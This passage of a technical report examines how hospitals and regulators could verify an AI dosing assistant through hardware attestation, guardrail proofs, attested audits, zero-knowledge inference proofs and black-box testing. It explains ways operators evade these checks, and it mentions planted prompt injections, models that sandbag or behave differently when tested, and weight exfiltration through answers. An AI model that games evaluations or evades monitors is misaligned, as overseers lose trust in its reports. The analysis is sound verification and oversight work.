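and asking the hardware to sign a report that contains d and the program's measurement. A doctor who has kept the question and the answer can recalculate d, compare the measurement with the one the regulator published, and check the signature. If everything matches, the approved program received that question and returned that answer. If the measurement also covers the manifest, the doctor knows which rules the program had loaded.

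Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use this method against a developer who advertises a guardrail, meaning a filter or rule check around an AI agent, and then skips it. Their system works as follows:

1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program with public source code, so anyone can calculate the measurement it should have.
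2. The TEE loads the wrapper and measures it.
3. The developer loads the agent into the wrapper. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so its system prompt can stay secret.
4. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers through the guardrail.
5. The hardware signs a report for the answer, and the user checks it.

The researchers built this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's TEE, Nitro Enclaves. They then tampered with it by changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 attempts), a random byte of the signed report (100 attempts) or the answer shown to the user (100 attempts). The checks caught all 210 attempts. This confirms that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but the tests didn't include attacks on the hardware or attempts to get around the wrapper. Amazon both hosts the machines and signs the reports, so a developer would need only Amazon's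 help to forge one.

The headline figure for added delay, 34 per cent, is the average of two measurements on ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, one for the filter and one for the agent's answer. Including the two measurements on a set of factual questions lowers the average to about 30 per cent. Producing a signed report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, because the enclave has to hold a whole operating-system kernel and the guardrail software in memory. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50, which a hospital could easily afford.

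The measurements leave out the largest component, the agent's model (GPT-5.1), because it ran at an outside service. The content filter, Llama Guard 3, also ran at an outside service, so the signed report shows that the wrapper sent text to that service and acted on the reply, but not which model produced the reply. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, and Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust that service. If the dosing assistant used an outside model, the service could replace that model (silent change C) and every signature would still be valid.

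In a version for the messaging app Telegram, the agent can offer a signed report when someone asks a high-stakes question. The signed data leave out the question, so an operator could take a genuine "Yes, that dose is safe" from one conversation and present it as the answer to a different question. The hospitals should insist that every record cover both the question and the answer.

### A short check on the dose

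The rule-applying program in the dosing example compares the dose with 10 mg and looks for a pharmacist's confirmation. It always gives the same result for the same input. If reviewers have read the code, proof that it ran on an unconfirmed dose of 15 mg is also proof that it blocked that dose. The regulator can also test all 2,000 cases (doses from 0.1 to 100 mg in steps of 0.1 mg, each with and without confirmation) in less than a second.

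*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a similar check on every action before an AI agent takes it. The policy always gives the same decision for the same recorded inputs, so a third party can rerun it later to confirm the decision. Where the decision depends on a calculation, such as the dosage in the paper's example, the agent runs approved code and submits proof that the code ran correctly. The proof can come from a TEE or from a zero-knowledge argument, a mathematical method that needs no trusted hardware.

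A correct calculation can still start from a wrong number. If the notes give 80 kg for a patient who weighs 50 kg, a dose of 0.2 mg per kilogram comes out at 16 mg instead of 10 mg. The proof is still valid, so someone has to check the weight.

The comments cause a different problem, because the program never reads them. The parties could remove the comments field and accept only a drug, a dose and a time. They could also make the program add up all doses for the same patient over several hours, so that two entries of 10 mg count as 20. The model then couldn't recommend 20 mg without the program detecting it. The ward would lose useful remarks, such as a warning about a patient's kidneys, unless staff received them through a separate channel that can't recommend doses.

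Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, tested exact checks on more complicated behaviour. KNOX is a prototype regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which regulators can observe an AI system before its release. For each request, a planning model lists the tool calls it expects the agent to make. A monitor inside a TEE then hashes each action the agent attempts and blocks it unless the hash matches the next expected action. The researchers planted malicious instructions in the agents' tool results, as an attacker might on a web page. With agents built on three models, the monitor blocked every unauthorised call and allowed every expected one. Together, the checks added less than 1 per cent to the running time.

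The monitor can't see what a tool does internally. In a test, it stopped only 74 of 100 forbidden requests to the operating system by itself, and stopping the rest required the operating system's own restrictions. The hardware's signature doesn't directly confirm that those restrictions were switched on, and Duddu and colleagues leave that confirmation for future work.

A perfect score also means only that the agent followed the plan. A language model writes the plan, and if the plan lists the wrong recipient for a patient's notes, the monitor will let the agent send them to that recipient. The dosing limit is easier to defend because people wrote it and three parties approved it before any request arrived.

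### A learned filter

A filter trained on examples has no line of code that contains its rule, and it makes mistakes. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 caught 54 of every 100 unsafe examples from ToxicChat (recall 0.54), and 59 of every 100 examples it flagged were unsafe (precision 0.59). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56 out of 1. The researchers didn't try to improve the filter because they were studying how to prove that it ran.

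Suppose the dosing parties added a filter for comments that invite a repeat dose, and it caught the same share. Of 100 such comments, 46 would reach the wards, each with a valid proof that the filter had checked it.

An operator who wanted to get a comment through could do better than that by testing phrasings on its own copy of the guardrail, which has to be public so that users can calculate its measurement. If each phrasing had a 46 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, five attempts would find one that passed about 95 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety. They also suggest letting developers load only text prompts, because the agent might exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run commands inside the enclave and avoid the filter.

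They recommend that users ask for guardrails that the research community considers best practice, since few users will evaluate one themselves. Users would then depend on the community's judgement, which may be better than their own but can still be wrong. The dosing parties could instead keep the filter secret and publish only a commitment to it, as with the private prompt, but an auditor would have to test the filter, and the operator must not have a copy.

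For one of its rules, KNOX uses a language model as a judge of whether sending personal data complies with European or American privacy law, because an exact comparison can't settle that. A hospital's agent may be allowed to send lab results to an insurer for payment but not to a marketing company. The judge blocked every non-compliant disclosure by two of the agents but only 81.8 per cent of those by the third. It allowed 90 to 96 per cent of the compliant ones.

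The two perfect results come from at most 75 different non-compliant cases. With no misses in n cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, which is 4 per cent for 75 cases. The exact checks had no such uncertainty, because reviewers can read the comparison. Duddu and colleagues likewise call the exact checks sound by construction, but they could only measure the judge's accuracy, not prove it.

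### A policy that exists only in the weights

Suppose the parties dropped the checking program and relied on a model that had learned to always ask for a pharmacist above 10 mg. The manifest would then contain no program that enforces the limit, though the system prompt might mention it. Proof that a model with the approved hash gave an answer would be no evidence that the answer followed the rule, so verifiers would have to rely on tests of that model. Dalrymple and colleagues want to replace such tests with a formal guarantee, but nobody can yet give one for a large language model on a ward.

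Tests are difficult to share when the parties distrust each other. The model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the owner can't train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run the tests in a TEE that neither side can look into. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the TEE, the owner sends it in encrypted form to a TEE that quantises it. The hardware signs a statement containing the hashes of the original and the smaller model.
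2. **Audit.** The owner sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and test program. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and publishes one overall score in a transparency log, with a signed statement that identifies the model and the test.
3. **Use.** The TEE that serves users fetches these statements and refuses to run a model with a different hash. With every answer, the user gets a signed record of the model, the question, the answer and the score.

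The preparation step helps with the operator that requantises every week, because the regulator could distinguish a routine conversion from a replaced model without seeing the weights. Implementers should check the audit step, however, because the pseudocode signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although the text says the signature ties all three together. If the score were unsigned, the operator could publish a different one beside a valid signature.

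Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that an owner could rely on an audit of the smaller model when running the full one. In their tests, versions of one model at 2, 4 and 8 bits gave toxic answers to 10, 12 and 11 of 500 prompts, so rounding made no visible difference. But the 4-bit version in the TEE answered 51.4 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the 16-bit version on a GPU. Other differences between the two set-ups may explain part of that gap. The dosing parties should therefore audit the version that will serve the wards.

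### What an attested audit costs

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Nitro Enclaves couldn't use a GPU, so the researchers compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a GPU:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary server, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
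| Ordinary server, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper reports that its prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that ratio is for the ordinary four-core server, which costs $2.61 per 100,000 tokens against the GPU's $0.12. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU, since 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours at 1.84 per second and the enclave costs $0.38 an hour.

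Schnabl and colleagues expected that confidential GPUs would reduce the overhead to about five times. Asad and Grunseid's tests on Blackwell GPUs suggest that this was too cautious, since in many of them well-configured software lost only a few per cent of its performance. An audit needs far fewer tokens than a service with thousands of users, so a hospital could probably afford one even at the prototype's prices, though it would have to wait for the result.

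### A score describes past tests

An audit in March can't show how the model will treat a patient in June whose notes resemble none of the test questions. The hash check in the third step confirms that the model in use is still the one that passed in March, so retraining hasn't made the score out of date, but it doesn't fix the mismatch between the test questions and the patients.

Even if the questions are representative and the model passes 500 dosing tests without a mistake, its true error rate could still be up to about 0.6 per cent. The wards receive 30 recommendations a day between 10 and 20 mg, so that rate would let about 65 through each year without a pharmacist. To lower that upper limit to one a year, the audit would need roughly 33,000 tests without a mistake.

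A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately do badly in evaluations. A model could also do the opposite, asking for a pharmacist in every test but not on the wards. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model for the test, but the model could still notice that the questions look artificial. The auditor could reduce this risk by using real notes with the names removed.

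If a patient comes to harm, the hospital can also use the signed records to show that the audited model gave the answer, so the operator can't blame a different version. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator could show in court which model was driving. The parties could treat the audit score as an estimate, add every failure on the wards to the next audit, and repeat the audit each month. They should also test the model together with its system prompt, because a score for the model alone is weak evidence of how it behaves when that prompt includes an instruction to split doses.

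*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends signed evidence from audits to other operations, covering training, fine-tuning, quantisation, evaluation and chat sessions. Ordinary remote attestation checks for one particular program, whereas property attestation checks whether a claim about a model is true, for example that it reached a certain accuracy or came from a certain dataset. The verifier does this by comparing the evidence with reference values from an authority it trusts. PAL\*M runs on Intel processors with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs and added less than 11 per cent to the time of common operations.

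Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the operator controls. Training reads their records in random order, which would change an ordinary hash. PAL\*M uses a hash that doesn't depend on order and adds each record to it when the program reads the record, so swapping a record on the disk changes the final value.

Records of whole chat sessions would help the hospitals more than records of single answers. If the model recommends 10 mg in one answer and another 10 mg in the next, each answer looks acceptable by itself. The hospitals need a record of both to find the 20 mg total, and a person or program still has to add up the doses.

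The table compares what a valid record tells the hospitals about each kind of rule.

| Where the 10 mg rule is | What "these rules ran" implies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A short program that reads the dose | The program blocked every unconfirmed dose above 10 mg that it read | The dose is in a place the program doesn't read, or the patient's weight is wrong |
| A trained filter | The filter examined the text and found nothing to block | The filter misses some bad text, and an operator can search for text that it misses |
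| The weights alone | The approved model wrote the answer | Any answer is possible, and past tests only show how often the model failed on similar questions |

The parties can combine these methods. A model with a good audit score makes fewer bad recommendations, a filter catches some of the rest, and the short program enforces the part of the rule that it can check. The dosing limit suits this arrangement because it is a number. A rule such as "never pressure a patient into accepting a drug" sets no numerical limit, and evidence that it ran will always be weaker than evidence that the dosing limit ran.

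### TRACE

Several groups are trying to standardise the records. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format from OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. The foundation announced on 25 August 2026 that it would provide neutral governance for the format.

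A TRACE record links the hardware environment, the software, the policies, the classification of the data and the tools that an agent used. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software library in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so the number of organisations using it may be much smaller. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the library's download page, calls it a developer preview and warns that changes before version 1.0 could break existing software.

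OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that if enough organisations used TRACE, they could limit what AI agents do and "prove what they actually did." For the dosing assistant, that would be true of the actions visible to the approved program. A record that the agent ran under the 10 mg policy would be strong evidence that it obeyed the policy if the policy were the short program, but weak evidence if it were a sentence in the system prompt. The word "compliance" in the format's name covers both cases.

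### Internet-drafts on inference receipts

An inference receipt is a narrower record that covers one question and its answer. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format with 16 required fields, including hashes of the model, the question, the answer and the hardware's attestation report. The July 2026 version is an internet-draft that expires on 6 January 2027. Tsyrulnikov works for Cyntrisec, which also wrote the reference software.

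AIR is an individual proposal, although it is addressed to the IETF working group on remote attestation. Sharif's draft on signing model outputs is also an individual proposal, as are two drafts that Tsyrulnikov discusses, one on the identity of AI agents and one on records of refused requests. Anyone may submit such a draft, and its name includes an author's surname where a draft adopted by a working group would have "ietf". AIR builds on published IETF documents, such as RFC 9334, but that doesn't give the receipt format itself any official standing.

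The draft specifies which fields a verifier can check. A hospital that kept the question and answer can recompute their hashes and compare the model's hash with an approved one. The verifier cannot check the other fields, which contain whatever the program wrote there. One of these is the policy version, a text label that the operator chooses. A receipt for a dose under version 1 could therefore be labeled "version 2" and still have a valid signature. To prevent this, the dosing parties would need to add a field for the manifest's root hash and have the reviewed program fill it in.

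Matching hashes also don't prove that the named model produced the answer, since a dishonest program could sign any pair of texts. The receipt is useful only if the hospital has checked the program. On Amazon's enclaves, the reference software can trace the signing key to the hardware's report and compare the measurements, but on Intel's TDX it can't yet do so from the receipt alone. The receipt doesn't cover the GPU, so a hospital would need separate evidence that the chip running the model was in confidential mode.

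A receipt for Tuesday's dose may also depend on measurements taken when the system started on Monday. Other forms of attestation share this weakness. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft that a working group has published for public comment, aims to define checks that continue while a program runs, which MITRE says remain largely undefined.

The operator could also fail to produce a receipt for an embarrassing answer. Tsyrulnikov points out that a transparency log can't reveal a receipt that nobody submitted. In the dosing example, the hospital's record system could refuse any recommendation without a receipt, which would catch the omission before a nurse acted on it. But the comment inviting a second dose would still come with a receipt, because the approved program handled it.

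## Proofs and statistical tests that need no trusted hardware

Attestation reports and hardware-signed answers depend on a key inside a chip, and an operator with physical access to the machine may be able to forge them. Outsiders can also get evidence about the dosing assistant without trusting any chip. The operator can prove mathematically that an answer came from the approved model, or let the regulator repeat part of the work on another computer. If the operator refuses both, the hospitals can still send test questions and study the answers.

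The evidence gets weaker as the operator cooperates less. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of AI services, including 50 defences. Customers couldn't adopt any of the reviewed cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider on their own, so the hospitals would have to negotiate for these protections in the contract.

### Proving that an answer came from the approved model

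The operator first commits to the model by publishing a hash of its weights. For each answer, it then proves the statement

y = F(W, x, r),

where W stands for the committed weights, x for the whole input, r for the random seed that decides between likely words, and y for the answer. F is the procedure that runs the model. A hospital could check the statement by running F itself, but it would need the weights and an expensive GPU.

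Proofs are useful because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying matrices. Suppose that one step of the model works like this:

```
W = | 2  1 |     x = (4, 5)     claimed result: y = (13, 15)
    | 0  3 |
```

Beforehand, the hospital picks secret random numbers e = (7, 2), and someone it trusts computes p = eW = (14, 13) from the approved weights. The hospital can then check any claimed result y by comparing e · y with p · x. Here both equal 121. If the operator had claimed y = (13, 16), e · y would have been 123.

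For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the check takes about 10,000 multiplications, while the full calculation takes 25 million. To pass off a wrong result, the operator has to make the errors cancel out against numbers it hasn't seen. Real systems calculate modulo a large prime. If the prime is about 2 billion, errors cancel by luck about once in 2 billion attempts.

*Maverick* (2026) describes a client that checks the server's matrix products itself. For a Llama 4 model with about 400 gigabytes of weights, the client stores only 3.3 gigabytes, and the server does no work beyond running the model. However, a client that collected enough inputs and products could probably solve for the weights, so the method suits models whose weights are already public.

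Anyone can check a cryptographic proof later without having taken part in producing it. The operator commits to the intermediate numbers of the calculation, hashes those commitments, and derives the random numbers for the check from the hash. The operator can't choose convenient random numbers, because any change to the commitments changes the hash. For steps such as exponentials, the operator proves that each result appears in a public table. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, because it reveals only that the statement is true.

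### Sable, zkLLM and FlashProve

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, on a single GPU. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds to produce and was 134.8 MiB, and one ordinary processor core checked it in 19 seconds. Proving took about 50 times as long as running the model.

zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens. Sable therefore handled about five times as much work, counted as weights multiplied by tokens, in about a ninth of the time. Part of the gain comes from a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores. zkLLM also keeps the weights secret, which Sable doesn't do.

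Solberg estimates that each proof costs 6.4 cents. If the operator proved each of the 30 daily recommendations between 10 and 20 mg, it would spend about $2 a day, and the hospitals would receive about 4 gigabytes of proofs. A nurse wouldn't want to wait the minute and a half that a proof takes, so the proof would probably arrive after the recommendation.

The proof covers where the answer stops as well as its text. Otherwise an operator could cut "Give 10 mg. Do not repeat within four hours" after the first sentence. The random seed depends on a number the client supplies, so the operator can't try seeds until one produces the dose it wants. The operator could still refuse requests until a client's number gave a convenient seed, so Solberg suggests counting refusals.

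Exact proofs require exact arithmetic, so Sable replaces the usual model with a version that uses only integers. On a standard text collection, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. On a test of general knowledge, it scored 81.8 per cent, against 83.2 per cent for the original. The operator has to serve the integer version because that is the one the proof covers, so the dosing parties would need to test it before approving it.

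Each Sable proof also exposes a few weights. A client could reconstruct the entire model after about 19,000 proofs, or about 21 months at 30 proofs a day. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models with public weights.

Anthropic released FlashProve, which hides the model's weights, on 2 November 2026 and described it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prototype handles a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. It proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 to 21 seconds. Proving uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as normal serving.

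FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. They don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at once. A patient's notes could easily be longer. Each proof covers only one token of the answer by default, according to Solberg, and a reply that the operator cuts short still verifies as a shorter reply.

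Zero-knowledge proofs have progressed quickly. In 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, called them impractical for production because they took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Rinberg later helped develop FlashProve.

### A hidden prompt changes the statement

A proof covers the whole input x. If the operator puts a secret system prompt before the patient's notes, a hospital that knows only the notes has a different x from the one the model read, and the proof fails. Sable's verifier therefore needs the full sequence, including the system prompt and any guidelines the operator retrieves and adds to the notes.

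The operator might offer to prove a weaker claim, that there is some prompt for which the approved model gives this answer. The hospitals should refuse. A prompt with the instruction to write 20 mg as two entries of 10 mg would satisfy that claim, so the operator could make silent change C and still produce a valid proof.

A better solution uses the manifest's commitment to the private prompt. The operator proves that it knows a prompt matching the commitment, and that the model gave this answer when it received that prompt followed by the notes. The proof must cover the hash calculation and be zero-knowledge, so that the prompt stays hidden. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to do this for commercial models, but needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and part of the zero-knowledge argument is still open. For now, the regulator could read the prompt in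 confidence and check proofs on behalf of the hospitals.

The hospitals should take the commitments from the current approval record, not from the operator's server.

A proof about the model does not cover the program that compares the dose with the limit. The operator would need to prove separately that the approved program ran with the 10 mg file. That proof should take much less computation, because the program does little more than compare two numbers.

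### Re-running answers on another machine

If the operator won't produce proofs but will give the regulator a copy of the weights, the regulator can check an answer by repeating the computation. This takes less computing power than producing the answer did, because the model generates one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Rinberg and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to ten times.

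The regulator could compare activations, the numbers that the model calculates internally as it processes text. For 32 tokens, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces about 262 kilobytes of them. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) describes a method that keeps only the largest activations and their positions, and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The operator sends the fingerprint with the answer. The regulator runs the same text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the activations match, allowing for small differences. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms.

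However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the approved model processed the text, not that the model generated it. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can write any text and calculate a matching fingerprint afterwards. For example, the dosing operator could type "the nurse may repeat the dose straight away", run the sentence through the approved model, and send a genuine fingerprint.

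Fixing the random seed lets a regulator check which token the model should have produced. Suppose the model gives the next token a 60 per cent chance of being "10", a 30 per cent chance of being "15" and a 10 per cent chance of being "20". The computer derives a number u between 0 and 1 from the seed, then writes "10" if u is below 0.6, "15" if u is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "20" otherwise. If u is 0.72 but the answer contains "20" instead of "15", a regulator who knows the seed can see that something is wrong. Token-DiFR, a test based on this idea, distinguished a model rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

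### Numerical differences and deterministic inference

The rounding differences that make training runs hard to repeat can also change a model's answers. If one honest machine calculates a 60 per cent chance for "10" and another calculates 59 per cent, they choose different tokens whenever the random number u falls between 0.59 and 0.60, or about once in 100 draws.

When a model is rerun with a fixed seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens typically match. At 98 per cent, a 300-token answer would match in full only about once in 430 attempts, and the two texts could diverge after an early mismatch. The regulator therefore feeds in the operator's text and checks each token given the ones before it. It should expect about six mismatches in 300 tokens and investigate if it finds 20.

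Fingerprints need a similar tolerance, and a dishonest operator can hide small changes within it. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much room this tolerance leaves for an intruder to smuggle out stolen weights by adjusting the wording of ordinary answers. They designed a separate verification server to catch the theft. In tests on an open model with 30 billion weights, its checks made the theft at least 200 times slower but couldn't stop it completely.

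Their server belongs to the company that runs the model. In the dosing example, the regulator would have to run the server where the operator can't tamper with it, and the wards would supply the answers so that the operator couldn't leave any out. Suppose the regulator re-runs three of the 30 daily recommendations between 10 and 20 mg, chosen at random, and the operator tampers with one of the 30 each day. The regulator has a 10 per cent chance of picking the tampered one on any day and about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one over 30 days. The regulator would also have to read patients' notes, and the operator must not know in advance which answers will be picked.

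Deterministic inference removes the need for tolerance, because the same input always gives the same output, bit for bit. Ordinary serving software doesn't guarantee this. Solberg explains that results vary with the GPU routine, the order of additions and the batch shape (how many requests the GPU handles together). The same input may therefore get a different answer when the server is busy.

Sable's integer model avoids the problem. In Solberg's tests, it wrote answers about as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version when serving one request at a time, and at 79 per cent of the 8-bit version's speed when serving 32. It took 2.7 times as long as the 8-bit version to read 32 prompts. Although it is slower with many requests, it lets the regulator treat a single mismatched token as evidence of tampering or a fault.

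Determinism also lets a regulator settle disputes with little computation. If the operator and a hospital that holds the weights get different doses, each commits to its intermediate results. The regulator asks both for the result halfway through. If the results agree, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The regulator then halves the remaining range in the same way. With a million steps, 20 rounds isolate one step, and the regulator reruns only that step. The method works if at least one of the two parties is honest.

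### Testing the answers from outside

If the operator won't cooperate at all, the hospitals can still query the system. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) sends the same prompts to a service and to a trusted copy of the model, then uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

Suppose that the hospitals ask each system ten times about the same invented patient, who needs 20 mg. The trusted copy always writes one entry, so that the pharmacist has to confirm it. The service writes one entry five times and two entries of 10 mg five times. The researchers' statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity of answers within each set with the similarity across the two sets:

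MMD² = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity across the sets).

Two answers have similarity 1 if they are the same and 0 if they aren't, and each answer is also compared with itself. The result is 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. To judge whether chance could explain this, the hospitals pool the 20 answers and divide them into two sets of ten in every possible way. Of the 184,756 divisions, 6,006 (about 3.3 per cent) give a value as high as 0.5. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the hospitals would conclude that the systems differ. Long answers are rarely identical, so the real test uses a finer measure of how similar two texts are.

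A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. In this example, the service splits the dose half the time, and the result is significant only if at least five of the ten answers split it, which happens in 62 per cent of cases. Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4 per cent across the alterations they tried, with an average of about ten samples per prompt. At that median, the test would miss an altered model more than one time in five.

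The trusted copy needs the reference weights and the service's system prompt, and outsiders have neither for a closed model. The hospitals could save answers on the day they approve version 2 and repeat the questions each month, but a difference would show only that the service's behaviour had changed. It wouldn't show whether the operator had changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, or whether the saved answers came from the approved version.

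The questions should look like real requests and come from ordinary ward accounts, or the operator could answer them with an honest copy.

The table applies the three approaches to the five silent changes. The outside queries include direct questions as well as the two-sample test.

| Silent change | Proof with every answer | Re-running a sample of answers | Queries from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
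| A: edits the rule file; B: alters the program | The proof fails only if it covers the dose check and the rule file as well as the model | The regulator finds an unconfirmed 15 mg dose if it re-runs the dose check too | A test patient who needs 15 mg gets it without a pharmacist |
| C: replaces the model or prompt | The proof fails because the weights or the prompt don't match the commitments | The tokens or fingerprints differ, unless the change is within the tolerance | The answers shift, but a small sample may miss it |
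| D: sends the night staff to another copy | The night staff's computers have to check the proofs | The sample has to include the night staff's answers | The queries have to come from the night staff's accounts |
| E: returns to version 1 | The proof is valid for version 1, so the ward has to compare it with the current record | Re-running under version 2 gives a different outcome for a 15 mg dose | The 15 mg patient exposes the old limit |

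### Changing one rule in 100,000 requests

Zhou and colleagues' definition of service integrity requires, in part, that the answers served to every question in the customer's workload stay close to those of the model the customer paid for. An outside test can check this only for the questions it includes.

Imagine that version 2 also forbids the painkiller for patients who take a certain rare medicine, and that one request in 100,000 concerns such a patient. The operator deletes this rule and changes nothing else. The regulator sends randomly generated patients and knows the correct answer for each. After n queries, its chance of having seen at least one wrong answer is

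1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

For a 95 per cent chance, n has to be about 300,000. At 1,000 queries a day, that takes 300 days.

A two-sample test needs more queries, because a single wrong answer could be due to chance. If the trusted copy never gives the wrong answer, the service must give it six times before the difference is statistically significant. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing six, the regulator would need to send about 1.05 million queries to the service and the same number to the trusted copy.

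Targeted queries are better than random ones for checking a rule that the regulator knows about. For example, the regulator can test a rule about a rare medicine directly by inventing one patient who takes it. A few hundred targeted queries may be enough for a specification with 200 rules. But the operator could add a secret exception. If the exception applies only when 20 particular facts about a patient are all true, and each fact independently has a 50 per cent chance of being true, it affects one request in 1,048,576. The regulator would need about 3.1 million random queries to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

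Proofs can detect such a change much sooner. If the operator retrains the model to ignore the rule, every proof fails against the old commitment, even for patients the change doesn't affect. If the operator keeps the approved model and switches to another only for patients who take the rare medicine, the proofs fail only for those patients, but a ward that checks every proof will reject the first such answer. A regulator that re-runs one answer in ten would need about 3 million real requests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching such an answer.
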